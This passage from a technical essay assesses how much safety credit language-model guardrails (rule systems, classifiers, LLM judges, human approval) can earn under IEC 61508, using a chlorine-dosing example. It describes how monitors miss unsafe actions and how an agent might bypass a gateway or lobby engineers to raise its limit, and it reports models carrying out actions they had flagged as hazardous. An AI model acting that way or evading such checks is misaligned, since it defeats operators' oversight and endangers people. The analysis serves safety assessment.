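0.99 × (10⁻⁴)² + 0.01 × 0.5² ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻³,

which is about 96 times higher. With ten unsafe commands a year, the plant would expect an overdose every 40 years, not every 3,800.

The second guardrail adds so little because a command that gets past the first is almost certainly one of the difficult ones, and the second misses about half of those. A third guardrail of the same kind would only halve the joint miss rate again, to about 1.25 × 10⁻³, whereas multiplying the three separate miss rates would give 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. Testing each guardrail separately would not reveal the problem, since each would show the expected miss rate of about one in 200.

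### What diversity is still worth

In 1997 Les Hatton reanalysed the data from the 27 versions. Daniels and Tudor quote his conclusion that a majority vote among three versions was on average 5 to 9 times better than a single version typical of the state of the art. He accepted that independent versions would have improved reliability far more, but thought N-version programming preferable where failures are costly, because nobody knew how to write one really good version. Daniels and Tudor note that his figure rests on a single experiment and on the programming practice of its time. Knight and Leveson had written in 1990 that claims of ultra-high reliability for N-version programming were still unproven.

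Safety functions often need only one working protection, and for these the data are more encouraging than the dispute suggests. In Knight and Leveson's tables, an average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and two different versions chosen at random failed together on about 13. If the versions had failed independently, that figure would have been about 0.4. Multiplying the failure probabilities would therefore have underestimated the rate of joint failure by a factor of 36, but adding a second version still reduced the failure rate by a factor of 54 on average.

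Popov and Strigini (1998) note in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* that Eckhardt and Lee's model describes a randomly chosen pair, whereas an assessor has to judge the specific pair a plant installs. Four pairs from the experiment, each combining versions from different universities, show how much pairs can differ.

| Versions | Failures of each in a million tests | Joint failures | Joint failures if independent |
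|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 12 | 71 and 427 | 71 | 0.03 |
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 323 | 0.3 |
| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 52 | 22 |
| 7 and 24 | 71 and 260 | 0 | 0.02 |

Version 12 failed on every input that version 7 failed on, so adding it to version 7 would have prevented none of those failures, whereas adding version 24 would have prevented all of them. An assessor who knew only the individual failure rates could not have distinguished between versions 12 and 24.

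Engineers can reduce the chance that both protections miss the same command by giving them different tasks. If the protections find different inputs difficult, the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose again that each guardrail has a difficult 1% of unsafe commands that it misses half the time, but that the commands difficult for one are easy for the other. The joint miss rate falls to about 10⁻⁶, 26 times lower than if the guardrails failed independently.

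The usual way to achieve this is functional diversity, in which each protection measures a different quantity. For example, one reactor protection might monitor temperature and the other pressure. The nuclear regulators require functional diversity wherever possible, and suggest that if one safety system uses a computer, the other should be a simple system without one. The benefit shrinks if both protections run on the same operating system. The dose limit and the concentration trip at the water plant are already functionally diverse.

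How much credit separate development earns is a matter of judgement. According to the task force, nobody can confirm precisely how far it has reduced joint failures, and the probability that both systems fail together could be anything from zero to the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of the better system. The regulators do not accept several weak systems in place of one good one, such as four with a PFD of 10⁻¹ instead of one with 10⁻⁴. They also do not accept diversity as a substitute for evidence that each system meets its own specification.

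Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that separate protections fail independently when the required reliability is extremely high. To show with 95% confidence that two protections fail together on fewer than one demand in a million, testers must run the pair on three million demands without a joint failure, which is as many as they would need to show the same failure rate for a single protection.

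### A second channel that may be perfect

In one arrangement, engineers can multiply two probabilities without assuming that the failures are independent. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex channel A and a channel B that is simple enough to have no dangerous faults. Either can bring the system to a safe state. Their example is the Sizewell B reactor, whose primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim credibly that all are correct. That system was required to have a probability of failure on demand no worse than 10⁻³. The secondary system is hardwired and does much less.

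Littlewood and Rushby show that

probability that the system fails on a demand ≤ p_A × p_B,

where p_A is the PFD of channel A and p_B is the probability that channel B is imperfect. A perfect channel never fails dangerously, however long it runs. It may still have harmless faults or depart from details of its specification.

The proof depends on the difference between failing and being imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Difficult demands make both channels more likely to fail, so their PFDs cannot simply be multiplied. But whether B has a dangerous fault does not depend on the demand. If p_A and p_B are known, a failure of A on a particular demand therefore does not change the probability that B is imperfect, and the two probabilities can be multiplied. The bound is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time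 A does.

For the water plant, suppose a guardrail misses one unsafe command in 100, and an assessor puts the chance of a dangerous fault in the coded dose limit at one in 1,000. The bound is

10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵,

which is the miss rate the plant needs. Supporting the guardrail's figure takes about 300 independent tests, compared with 300,000 for a guardrail that has to meet the target alone. The rest of the evidence is a proof and a review of a few lines of code.

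The figure of 10⁻⁵ includes the assessor's uncertainty about the dose limit. A perfect limit stops every overdose, but if the limit is faulty, the guardrail may be the only protection left, and the plant could have an overdose every ten years. An assessor who accepts the bound accepts a one in 1,000 chance that the limit is faulty.

The argument also has several assumptions:

- Each channel can reach the safe state without the other.
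- The channels share very little equipment. Littlewood and Rushby mention an Airbus A330 accident in 2008, caused by a poor algorithm for filtering sensor data, as a reminder that sensor processing can defeat otherwise diverse channels.
- The engineers have identified the right dangerous failures.
- Random hardware failures are covered separately, since the bound leaves them out.

A further difficulty is that nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may be linked. A misunderstood requirement, for example, could both raise the failure rate of A and make B imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby treat such cases as a separate probability C that both channels fail for a common reason. The estimate becomes

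C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates when there is no such common cause.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, works through an example with P_A and P_B both at 10⁻³. For C, it uses 10⁻⁵, which it gives as the lowest figure that anyone may claim for common-cause faults in the British nuclear industry. The total is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, though this number is best read as an illustration because the chapter quotes the limit per operating hour but applies it per demand. About nine tenths of the total comes from C. Making channel A ten times more reliable would only reduce the total to 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, so the effort would be better spent checking the requirements and the shared parts.

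*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) continues the work on how an assessor with limited knowledge can reason cautiously about this architecture. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) extends it to a channel B that is only "quasi-perfect", meaning that it fails on at most a tiny fraction ε of demands. If B is probably quasi-perfect, the system's probability of failure on demand is at most ε plus p_A times the chance that B is not quasi-perfect. An assessor who finds it hard to believe that software is perfect may find quasi-perfection easier to accept.

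The bound favours simple monitors because p_B can be small only if people can analyse the whole of channel B. For a second language model, p_B is effectively 1, so the bound is p_A and the second model earns no credit from this argument, even if it catches many commands in practice.

### Shared errors between language models

Language models from different companies may still share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. One had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other collection, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options,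 they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on their errors. More accurate models did too, even when they had different makers and architectures. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A buyer therefore cannot rely on supplier names to choose two models with different weaknesses.

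These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they do not show how often two models are wrong together. For a vote or a model grader, the harm comes from models agreeing on the same wrong answer. Two guardrails that each either block or allow a command can be wrong about an unsafe command only by allowing it, so the plant's operators need to know how often both do.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that is closer to this question. It compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

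κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and a κ of 1 means that they always agree. The full measure also takes account of how confident each model is in each option. For yes-or-no decisions by two guardrails with the same miss rate m, the formula implies that the joint miss rate is

m² + κ × m × (1 − m).

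This has the same form as Eckhardt and Lee's result, with the second term in place of the variance. Suppose κ is 0.1, an invented value that seems low. If two guardrails each miss one command in 100, both miss about 11 in 10,000, which is 11 times the rate obtained by multiplying. If each misses one in 1,000, the joint rate is about 100 times the multiplied rate. For a given κ, multiplying understates the joint rate by a larger factor as the guardrails improve.

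κ itself may also grow. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The trend was only slightly stronger on harder questions, so the difficulty of the questions does not explain most of it. The same paper also finds that models used as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

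Direct counts of joint failure are less common. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed on 160 of more than 12,000 questions. Even if each model had been wrong 70% of the time, independent failures would produce about 0.02 such questions on average. Errors in the answer key may account for some of the 160, since models that answered those questions correctly would be marked wrong.

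*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) shows that the problem persists in newer models. It tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions about the country's legal system. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models in the vote explain part of the shortfall, but independent errors would mostly have cancelled out.

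At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 were wrong on 1.6%. If each model had been wrong half the time, independently of the others, all 15 would have been wrong on only 0.003%. Exam questions about law are a poor guide to how guardrails would treat chemical doses, but the figures illustrate a designer's choice. A plant could let any one of 15 guardrails block a command, and would then miss only the unsafe commands that all 15 miss. But if each guardrail wrongly blocked 1% of safe commands, and these errors were independent, the plant would lose 14% of its safe commands. It would lose fewer if the guardrails tended to block the same safe commands, but they would give less protection if they also tended to miss the same unsafe ones.

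## Whether guardrails on a language-model agent can be credited

When an assessor credits a guardrail with a stated risk reduction, such as a factor of 10 or 1,000, the plant's designers use that figure in the accident calculation and may leave out protection they would otherwise have installed. A guardrail can therefore be worth installing even if it gets no credit.

Credit depends on five requirements. The table shows how they apply to the water plant's coded dose limit, which caps the pump's speed according to the measured water flow.

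| Requirement | Question for the assessor | The coded dose limit |
|---|---|---|
| A defined safety function | Which hazard does the guardrail prevent, and how? | It prevents chlorine overdoses by capping the dose at 3 milligrams per litre |
| Known demands | How often do unsafe commands arrive, and in what forms? | Any command above the cap counts, whatever led to it |
| A safe state reached in time | Does the guardrail act before harm occurs? | It acts within a tenth of a second, before the pump changes speed |
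| Evidence by Route 1S, 2S or 3S | Why believe that systematic faults are rare enough? | Developers can follow IEC 61508-3 (Route 1S) and prove the few lines of code correct |
| Enough independence from the agent | Can the agent disable or mislead it, or fail for the same reason? | It has its own controller and flow meter, and staff need a physical key to change it |

The dose limit meets all five.

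### Rules on tool calls

Other guardrails apply limits like the dose limit to any tool. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small programming language for such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. For example, when a household robot plans a "pour" action, a rule might check whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet and make the robot stop if it is not. The software checks the rules before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes.

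A triggered rule can also ask the user, run a prepared action or have the language model reconsider its plan. An assessor should give no credit for reconsidering, because it returns the decision to the component the rule is supposed to guard.

In the robot test, people wrote 12 rules to cover 250 hazardous tasks. The agent completed up to 79% of the tasks in a hazard category without the rules and none with them. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule took one to three milliseconds, while an agent's whole run took 10 to 25 seconds. However, the rules were based on detailed descriptions of the risks in the test, so the result shows that the software enforces its rules but doesn't show that people can foresee hazards without such descriptions.

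The test on a program-writing agent allows a rough estimate of the miss rate. The agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333. People who inspected them judged 275 dangerous and 58 harmless. Of the 89 unflagged programs, 58 belonged to two categories in which the agent had not produced the flaw it was asked for. If those 58 were harmless and the other 31 were all dangerous, the rules missed 31 of 306 dangerous programs, or about 10%.

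Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules, which caught 87% of the risky programs. Some rules failed because they protected only the files named in the examples o1 had received. For the robot, they report a recall of 71%, so the rules missed 29% of the hazardous cases. One rule banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

Newer systems offer stronger evidence about the rules themselves. With *Tether* (2026), a user can state a property that must always hold, for example that secret data never reach the agent. A language model then tries to write a proof that the rules preserve this property over sequences of actions of any length. A separate program, Lean, checks the proof and rejects it if it is faulty, so using a language model here is harmless. An assessor could accept such a proof as part of the evidence for Route 1S.

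The proof covers only the properties someone wrote down. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule system, warns that a deterministic system can still be incorrect and that having a set of rules does not prove that the policy is complete. Missing rules are a minor problem for the dose limit, where one number captures the hazard, but they are the main risk for an agent with 100 tools.

Rules also need the right data, such as the machine's current state. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, give the example of the command "set machine speed to 100 RPM", which is safe when the light curtain, a beam that detects people near the machine, is clear, and unsafe when someone has interrupted the beam. They built 15 pairs of cases, each with one command and two machine states that require opposite answers. They asked four language models to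 allow or deny the command in each case, and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right.

Without the machine state, no model could reliably tell the two cases apart, even with the safety rules. With the state, the models solved 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs. A simple program that applied the rules solved all 15, but Taukoor and colleagues had used the same rules to decide the right answers, so this was not an independent test. The sample is small, but the main point does not depend on it, because a guardrail that receives identical input in two cases that require opposite answers must get at least one wrong.

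The guardrail has to read the machine state from a source the agent cannot falsify, and the state must not change between the check and the action. Blocking a command whenever any reading has changed would cause needless stops. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) separates changes that make a planned action unsafe from changes that do not matter. It also cites an earlier result in which formal monitors caught most attacks but raised an alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs.

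Rules do not always make an agent less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small checks on tool arguments and database records could raise the share of tasks an agent completed, because they blocked mistakes that would have made the task fail. But *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from the checks it measured, so an assessor should judge the particular rules rather than the method in general.

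### Isolation and removal of access

Designers can also make a dangerous action impossible. At the water plant, the agent's computer could connect only to the dose limit, which accepts one number. The agent would have no password for the concentration trip and no network route to it. Nobody would then have to estimate how often the agent might try to change the trip's settings, because no attempt could reach the trip.

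Crediting a guardrail requires evidence that the agent has no way to act without passing through it. *guardscope* (2026) lists 15 paths by which a language model's decision can take effect. A gateway that checks requests to tool servers covers only some of them. The agent's software may start a tool server on its own computer, or the agent may write a program that opens a network connection directly. Neither action passes through the gateway, so even a perfect check there could not stop it.

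An agent can also influence its limit through other agents or people. If the dosing agent writes in its weekly report that the limit is too low, an engineer may raise it. The rules in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) can trace where information came from, even when it passes between agents. Tracing a recommendation through a conversation in the control room is harder, so the plant needs a separate review of any change to the limit.

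Isolation also needs upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article by the AI company about its programming agent, describes isolated environments as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. Under IEC 61508, each new permission is a change, so someone has to analyse its effect on safety. Isolation also cannot remove access that the agent needs for its job, such as the dosing agent's ability to request a dose.

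### Trained classifiers

A classifier can recognise dangers that nobody has expressed as a rule. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system Anthropic built to stop its models from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. The developers write a list of permitted and prohibited subjects, called the "constitution", and use a language model to generate requests and answers on these subjects. They then train two classifiers on this text. One screens each request, and the other scores the answer as Anthropic's model writes it and stops it when the score passes a threshold.

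In an automated test using attack methods kept out of the training data, the model refused over 95% of attempts with classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers therefore let through fewer than 6% of the attempts that the model would otherwise have answered. They also increased the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7%.

The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), needs about 3.5% of the computation of the previous generation. A linear probe gives every exchange a danger score, calculated as a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations. It passes the suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier a weight of 0.45. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system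 flagged 0.05% of requests.

The nearest figure to a miss rate is for the probe alone, which harmful answers got past in about 1.4% of about 7,000 stored attempts. Combining the probe with a classifier did better, but Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the same data they used for the comparison, which favours the combination. Testers who tried to break the full system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. Whoever finds a weakness can use it again, so this result does not mean a miss rate of one in 198,000.

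Pairing a probe with a separate classifier provides some diversity, despite the earlier results on correlated errors, because their scores agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers. But the probe depends on the model it guards. If the supplier retrains the model, the meaning of its activations may change, so the probe needs new weights and new tests.

Sharma and colleagues also report a fault relevant to the requirement to reach a safe state in time. An error in the surrounding software sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The protection failed even though the classifier was right, so a test of the classifier's accuracy alone would not have revealed the fault. An assessor therefore needs tests of the whole chain, from the unsafe output to the blocked action.

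Content classifiers are poorly suited to detecting physical hazards. Taukoor and colleagues tested Llama-Guard 3 and Granite Guardian 3 on 28 commands whose safety depended on the machine state. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of them. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12, but it also flagged 26 of 49 commands that the researchers had labelled harmless. Neither classifier received the machine state, so Granite Guardian 3's correct flags are not evidence that it could recognise a dangerous state.

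A plant could train a classifier for its own hazard and give it sensor readings. Route 1S would still be hard to use, because nobody can read the classifier's weights as a design. Route 2S would require an operating record for the same model under the same mix of demands. An assessor might accept some evidence under Route 3S if the classifier qualified for Class II of ISO/IEC TR 5469 and additional methods supported the claimed risk reduction. Littlewood and Rushby's argument for a possibly perfect second channel cannot be used here. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* states that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

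### A second language model as judge

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses a second language model to approve or block commands. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's engineers left out the agent's explanations so that the agent could not use them to get a command approved, and left out tool results because they might contain hostile instructions. The second model first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. It reasons at length only about the commands it has flagged, and may then allow them.

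| Test | Quick verdict alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage more than doubles the misses, but for an agent that sends 10,000 commands a year, it would cut wrongly blocked commands from about 850 to 40. A programmer may well prefer that trade-off, but the operator of a plant with a serious hazard might not. The 17% miss rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, about nine of them misses. The true rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence.

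In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not clearly given it permission to overwrite the project's history. Making the judge better at identifying dangerous commands would not prevent this kind of mistake.

Withholding tool results from the judge creates a problem for physical plants. If the agent reads the water level through a tool, the judge does not receive the reading and cannot account for a half-empty tank. Designers could send the judge the level directly from a separate sensor. But once the dose, flow and level are in fixed fields, a few lines of code can compare them more reliably than a language model can.

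This judge's miss rate also depends heavily on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study, gave Claude Code deliberately vague requests, such as to clean up branches or restart a service. The system missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 it should have allowed, according to a summary on a developer site, BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Some of the misses were file edits, which can take effect without reaching the judge. Of the actions that reached the judge and should have been blocked, it still missed 70%.

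In that study, a language model did the first labelling, with human checks, and the requests were harder than usual. The 81% is therefore no better an estimate of misses in ordinary use than the 5.7% for generated leaks. The gap between the two figures shows that the guardrail's miss rate depends on which unsafe commands it faces, so a plant that cannot describe the mistakes its agent will make cannot use either number.

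### Human approval

Companies often ask a person to approve each risky command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well this works. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a programming study. In each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

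The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The judge blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught only six that the judge allowed, so both missed

1,053 − 937 − 6 = 110

commands, or 10.4%. The judge alone missed 116. Adding a person to the judge would therefore have prevented about one in twenty of its misses. People also missed a larger share of the commands that the judge missed (95%) than of all the commands (86%), so the two do not fail independently.

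Fatigue explains part of this. Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they refused only about 5%. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of such requests. When Claude Code presents a whole plan, they reject 39% of those plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to questions that are rarer and more meaningful.

Anthropic ran the study to support its decision to replace routine approval with the judge, and the testers were not working on their own projects. An operator accountable for an overdose may be more careful than they were. The article also does not give the number of distinct dangerous commands. If many testers received the same few commands, the judge's 1,053 verdicts are far from independent. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

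IEC 61508's three routes apply to equipment and software, not people, so an operator could earn credit only by passing the four tests for an independent layer, one of which requires at least a tenfold reduction in risk. In the experiment, routine approval reduced the number of dangerous commands from 1,053 to 910, a factor of less than 1.2.

The water plant could instead ask for the operator's approval only when a dose is unusually high, and show the expected concentration, calculated without the agent. An operator who relies on the agent's own explanation of the dose would not be independent of it. The operator would also need enough time and a simple way to refuse. Unannounced drills could then test whether a tenfold reduction is realistic.

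### The agent's own training and instructions

Suppliers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and operators add written instructions. Both help, but neither is a separate protection, because both rely on the agent to recognise its own mistake. In Alt's laboratory tests, models often pointed out that an action was hazardous and then carried it out anyway.

Taukoor and colleagues used a model to translate plain requests into proposed changes to a machine's settings. They measured the effect of a written instruction to refuse unsafe changes. The table shows how many requests still led to a proposed change.

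| Request | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 35 values outside the permitted range | 30 | 7 |
| 87 requests to bypass a protection | 83 | 66 |
| 10 requests that claimed special authority | 10 | 10 |

The instruction worked best where the model had the permitted ranges and could compare two numbers. It had no effect on claims of authority, which the model could not check.

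Training and instructions can lower the estimate of how often the agent sends unsafe commands, but the safety argument cannot also count them as a guardrail, because that would use the same evidence twice. Nor can they lower the estimate below one unsafe command in about 11 years, the lowest rate that IEC 61508 allows a safety argument to assume for an ordinary control system.

### Miss rates and SIL bands

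The next table places the measured miss rates on the PFD scale, where SIL 1 covers failure on 1% to 10% of demands.

| Guardrail and test | Source | Missed | Nearest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written by people, risky programs | Wang and colleagues | Up to about 10% | Edge of SIL 1 |
| Rules written by o1, robot hazards | Wang and colleagues | 29% | Below SIL 1 |
| Classifiers, new attack methods | Sharma and colleagues | Under 6% | SIL 1 |
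| Linear probe, stored attempts | Cunningham and colleagues | About 1.4% | SIL 1 |
| Judge, generated data leaks | Anthropic | 5.7% | SIL 1 |
| Judge, real unwanted actions | Anthropic | 17% | Below SIL 1 |
| Judge, vague requests | BestHub | 81% | Below SIL 1 |
| Human approval | Anthropic | 86% | Below SIL 1 |

A guardrail with a miss rate in the SIL 1 band is not necessarily a SIL 1 protection, because a SIL applies to a complete safety function that also meets the requirements on systematic capability and hardware. The PFD scale is also wrong for a guardrail that faces ten demands a year or ten an hour. None of these tests took its unsafe commands from the plant where the guardrail would be used.

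### The dosing example completed

The water plant's agent sends ten unsafe commands a year, and the plant tolerates one overdose in 10,000 years. Suppose the concentration trip has a PFD of 10⁻² and fails independently of the guardrail. The guardrail may then miss a share of

10⁻⁴ per year ÷ (10 per year × 10⁻²) = 10⁻³,

or one unsafe command in 1,000. By the zero-failure formula, the plant needs 3,000 independent, realistic tests without a miss to support this at 95% confidence. Without the trip, it would need 300,000.

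The claim is testable because a test team could write 3,000 varied scenarios. Neither the linear probe nor the judge meets it, though neither was designed for chlorine. The probe's 1.4% is 14 times the 0.1% limit, and the judge's 17% is 170 times the limit.

If the assessor allows the guardrail only a factor of 10, the result is

10 per year × 0.1 × 10⁻² = 10⁻² per year,

or one overdose a century, which is 100 times too often.

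Even this credit overstates what the guardrail adds. A trip with a PFD of 10⁻² and yearly tests breaks about once in 50 years. With ten unsafe commands a year and no guardrail, one would soon reach the broken trip, so the plant would have an overdose about once in 50 years. A guardrail that stops nine in ten of these commands only about halves that frequency, because the yearly test would often find the broken trip before the next unsafe command got through.

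The coded dose limit is a better way to close the gap. Suppose it also breaks about once in 50 years and shares no cause of failure with the trip. When it breaks, the next unsafe command gets through to the trip, which stops the overdose 99 times in 100. Staff then find and repair the limit. The overdose frequency is

0.02 per year × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year,

or once in 5,000 years. Testing the trip every six months instead of every year halves its PFD, and the plant meets its target.

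This calculation gives the language-model guardrail no credit and does not depend on the agent's error rate. The plant's operators may still want the guardrail, because it could catch other mistakes that no rule covers. It can also reduce how often the trip shuts off the town's water.

### Positions on credit for guardrails

Some researchers favour deterministic checks for the final decision. *Tether* states that monitors based on language models cannot offer provable guarantees. In a related approach, *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) uses a language model to translate written regulations into formal conditions. It presents this as a bridge between probabilistic AI and the deterministic requirements of industrial safety, but does not claim full certification.

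This position has the best evidence behind it, but the test should be whether people can analyse a guardrail completely, not whether it is deterministic. A frozen classifier with random sampling switched off is deterministic, but nobody can say which commands it will miss. A valve fails at random and can still be certified to a SIL. People can analyse the dose limit completely, unlike the classifier, though this is harder to do for a large set of rules about what an agent may do than for a single limit. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that the value of formal checks depends as much on what the record of the agent's actions contains as on what the rules can express.

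Others would allow credit in proportion to measured performance. The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) supports this view. In an assume-guarantee argument, each part is guaranteed to behave in a certain way as long as stated assumptions hold, and here the guarantee is a probability. IEC 61511 sets a precedent for modest credit by allowing a tenfold risk reduction for ordinary control systems.

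A risk-reduction factor of 10 seems defensible for a frozen guardrail that watches for one hazard, receives trusted sensor data and faces demands that plant engineers can describe. The engineers would also have to keep checking for misses during operation. The precedent from conventional controllers does not extend further, because engineers understand how those controllers fail, while one language-model judge missed between 6% and 81% of unsafe actions, depending on the test. A factor of 1,000 would need evidence that nobody has yet published for such a guardrail.

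The most basic objection is that functional safety does not fit open-ended agents at all. Under IEC 61508, engineers start from a list of hazards and analyse how equipment might fail to prevent them. In an example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Every program worked as designed. Whether the action was dangerous depended on whose job it was and what the user meant, which no sensor measures.

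The objection is strong for an agent that can run any command on a company's computers, but weaker for an agent at a water plant, where designers can limit its output to a single dose and measure the result in the water. They can then apply the existing standards to everything outside the agent.

A brief search found no certificate under IEC 61508 for a language-model guardrail, and no public statement by a certification body on how much credit such a guardrail could receive. Taukoor and colleagues, whose work deals directly with industrial controllers, do not claim compliance with the standard. Until an assessor publishes a case, the limits below are a judgement based on the five requirements.

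| Guardrail | Possible claim | Route | What blocks a larger claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded limit on a measured quantity | The SIL that its hardware and development support | 1S, or 3S for existing code | Hazards that the quantity does not capture |
| Rules on tool calls | The same, for each hazard that the rules fully cover | 1S, or 3S for existing code | Missing rules, untrusted data and harmful sequences |
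| Isolation and removal of access | The blocked action drops out of the accident calculation | 1S or 3S for any software that provides the isolation | Unlisted paths, and access that the agent needs |
| Trained classifier | None under the usual reading of the 2010 edition; later perhaps a factor of 10 for one narrow hazard | 3S, with additional methods for AI | Unknown demands, and weights that nobody can analyse |
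| Second language model as judge | None at present | No established route | Miss rates that vary with the test, and errors shared with the agent |
| Human approval | None for routine requests; perhaps a factor of 10 for a rare, well-designed one | None of the three; assessed as a separate layer | Fatigue, and reliance on the agent's explanation |
| The agent's training and instructions | None as a protection; they may lower the assumed demand rate to one in 11 years | None | No independence from the agent |

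## Failure claims when an attacker chooses the inputs

An assessor who relies on a guardrail's measured miss rate assumes that future unsafe commands will resemble the ones in the test. Ordinary use determines how often each input occurs, and testers can sample from that operational profile. An attacker can break the assumption by choosing the inputs, and can submit an extremely rare one as often as they like.

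Suppose the water plant's guardrail has reached its target, misses exactly one unsafe command in 100,000, and is the only protection. With ten accidental unsafe commands a year, the plant expects one overdose in 10,000 years. Now suppose that someone has found one command that the guardrail misses and has a way to send it. A repeatable guardrail will let it through every time, so for this person the miss rate is 1. If a share a of all unsafe commands comes from such a person, the overall miss rate is

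(1 − a) × 10⁻⁵ + a.

If one malicious command arrives per century, among 1,000 accidental ones, then a is about 0.001. The miss rate is then about 100 times the limit, and the plant should expect one overdose per century. Improving the guardrail to one miss in a million accidental commands would barely lower the miss rate, which depends on how often attackers turn up. No test of the guardrail can measure that. Random sampling also helps little, because an attacker who repeats a command that the guardrail catches 99% of the time will get it through after 100 attempts on average.

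An attacker may not take long to find the missed command. Someone trying one random command a second would need 100,000 attempts on average, or about 28 hours. An attacker who learns from each refusal would probably need fewer.

*The Notion of Security Risk*, a book chapter, explains how safety and security differ by considering a bad state that a system can enter. For safety, engineers can ask how often the system enters that state in ordinary use, which gives a probability of harm even if nobody knows what the state is. For security, the chapter uses the term "chances" instead of probability, and starts with a vulnerability that exists but nobody knows about. At the water plant, those chances could rise from almost nothing to near certainty in an afternoon if someone published the missed command, even though the agent and the guardrail had not changed.

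### Checks against accidents and checks against people

Engineers already deal with this difference in industrial communication. A safety protocol adds a checksum to each message, and a randomly garbled message passes a 32-bit checksum about once in 4.3 billion cases. But the checksum formula is public, so an attacker who replaces the message can compute a valid checksum for the new one. Protecting against deliberate replacement requires a code made with a secret key.

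*On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain* (2022), a study of a wireless link for sensors and machines, concludes that making a protocol safe or secure does not automatically make it both. Adding encryption can invalidate the safety calculation, because engineers can no longer guarantee the risk reduction that a safety integrity level (SIL) requires. They have to show that the protocol still works in the worst case, when each bit has an even chance of being wrong.

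Safety specifications often rely on other measures to deal with attackers. The OPC Foundation, which publishes industrial communication standards, says that one of its safety specifications is meaningful only if other measures adequately reduce the risk of attack. Its compliance tests leave out security, on the assumption that the underlying mechanisms already provide it.

### Security in IEC 61508 and IEC 61511

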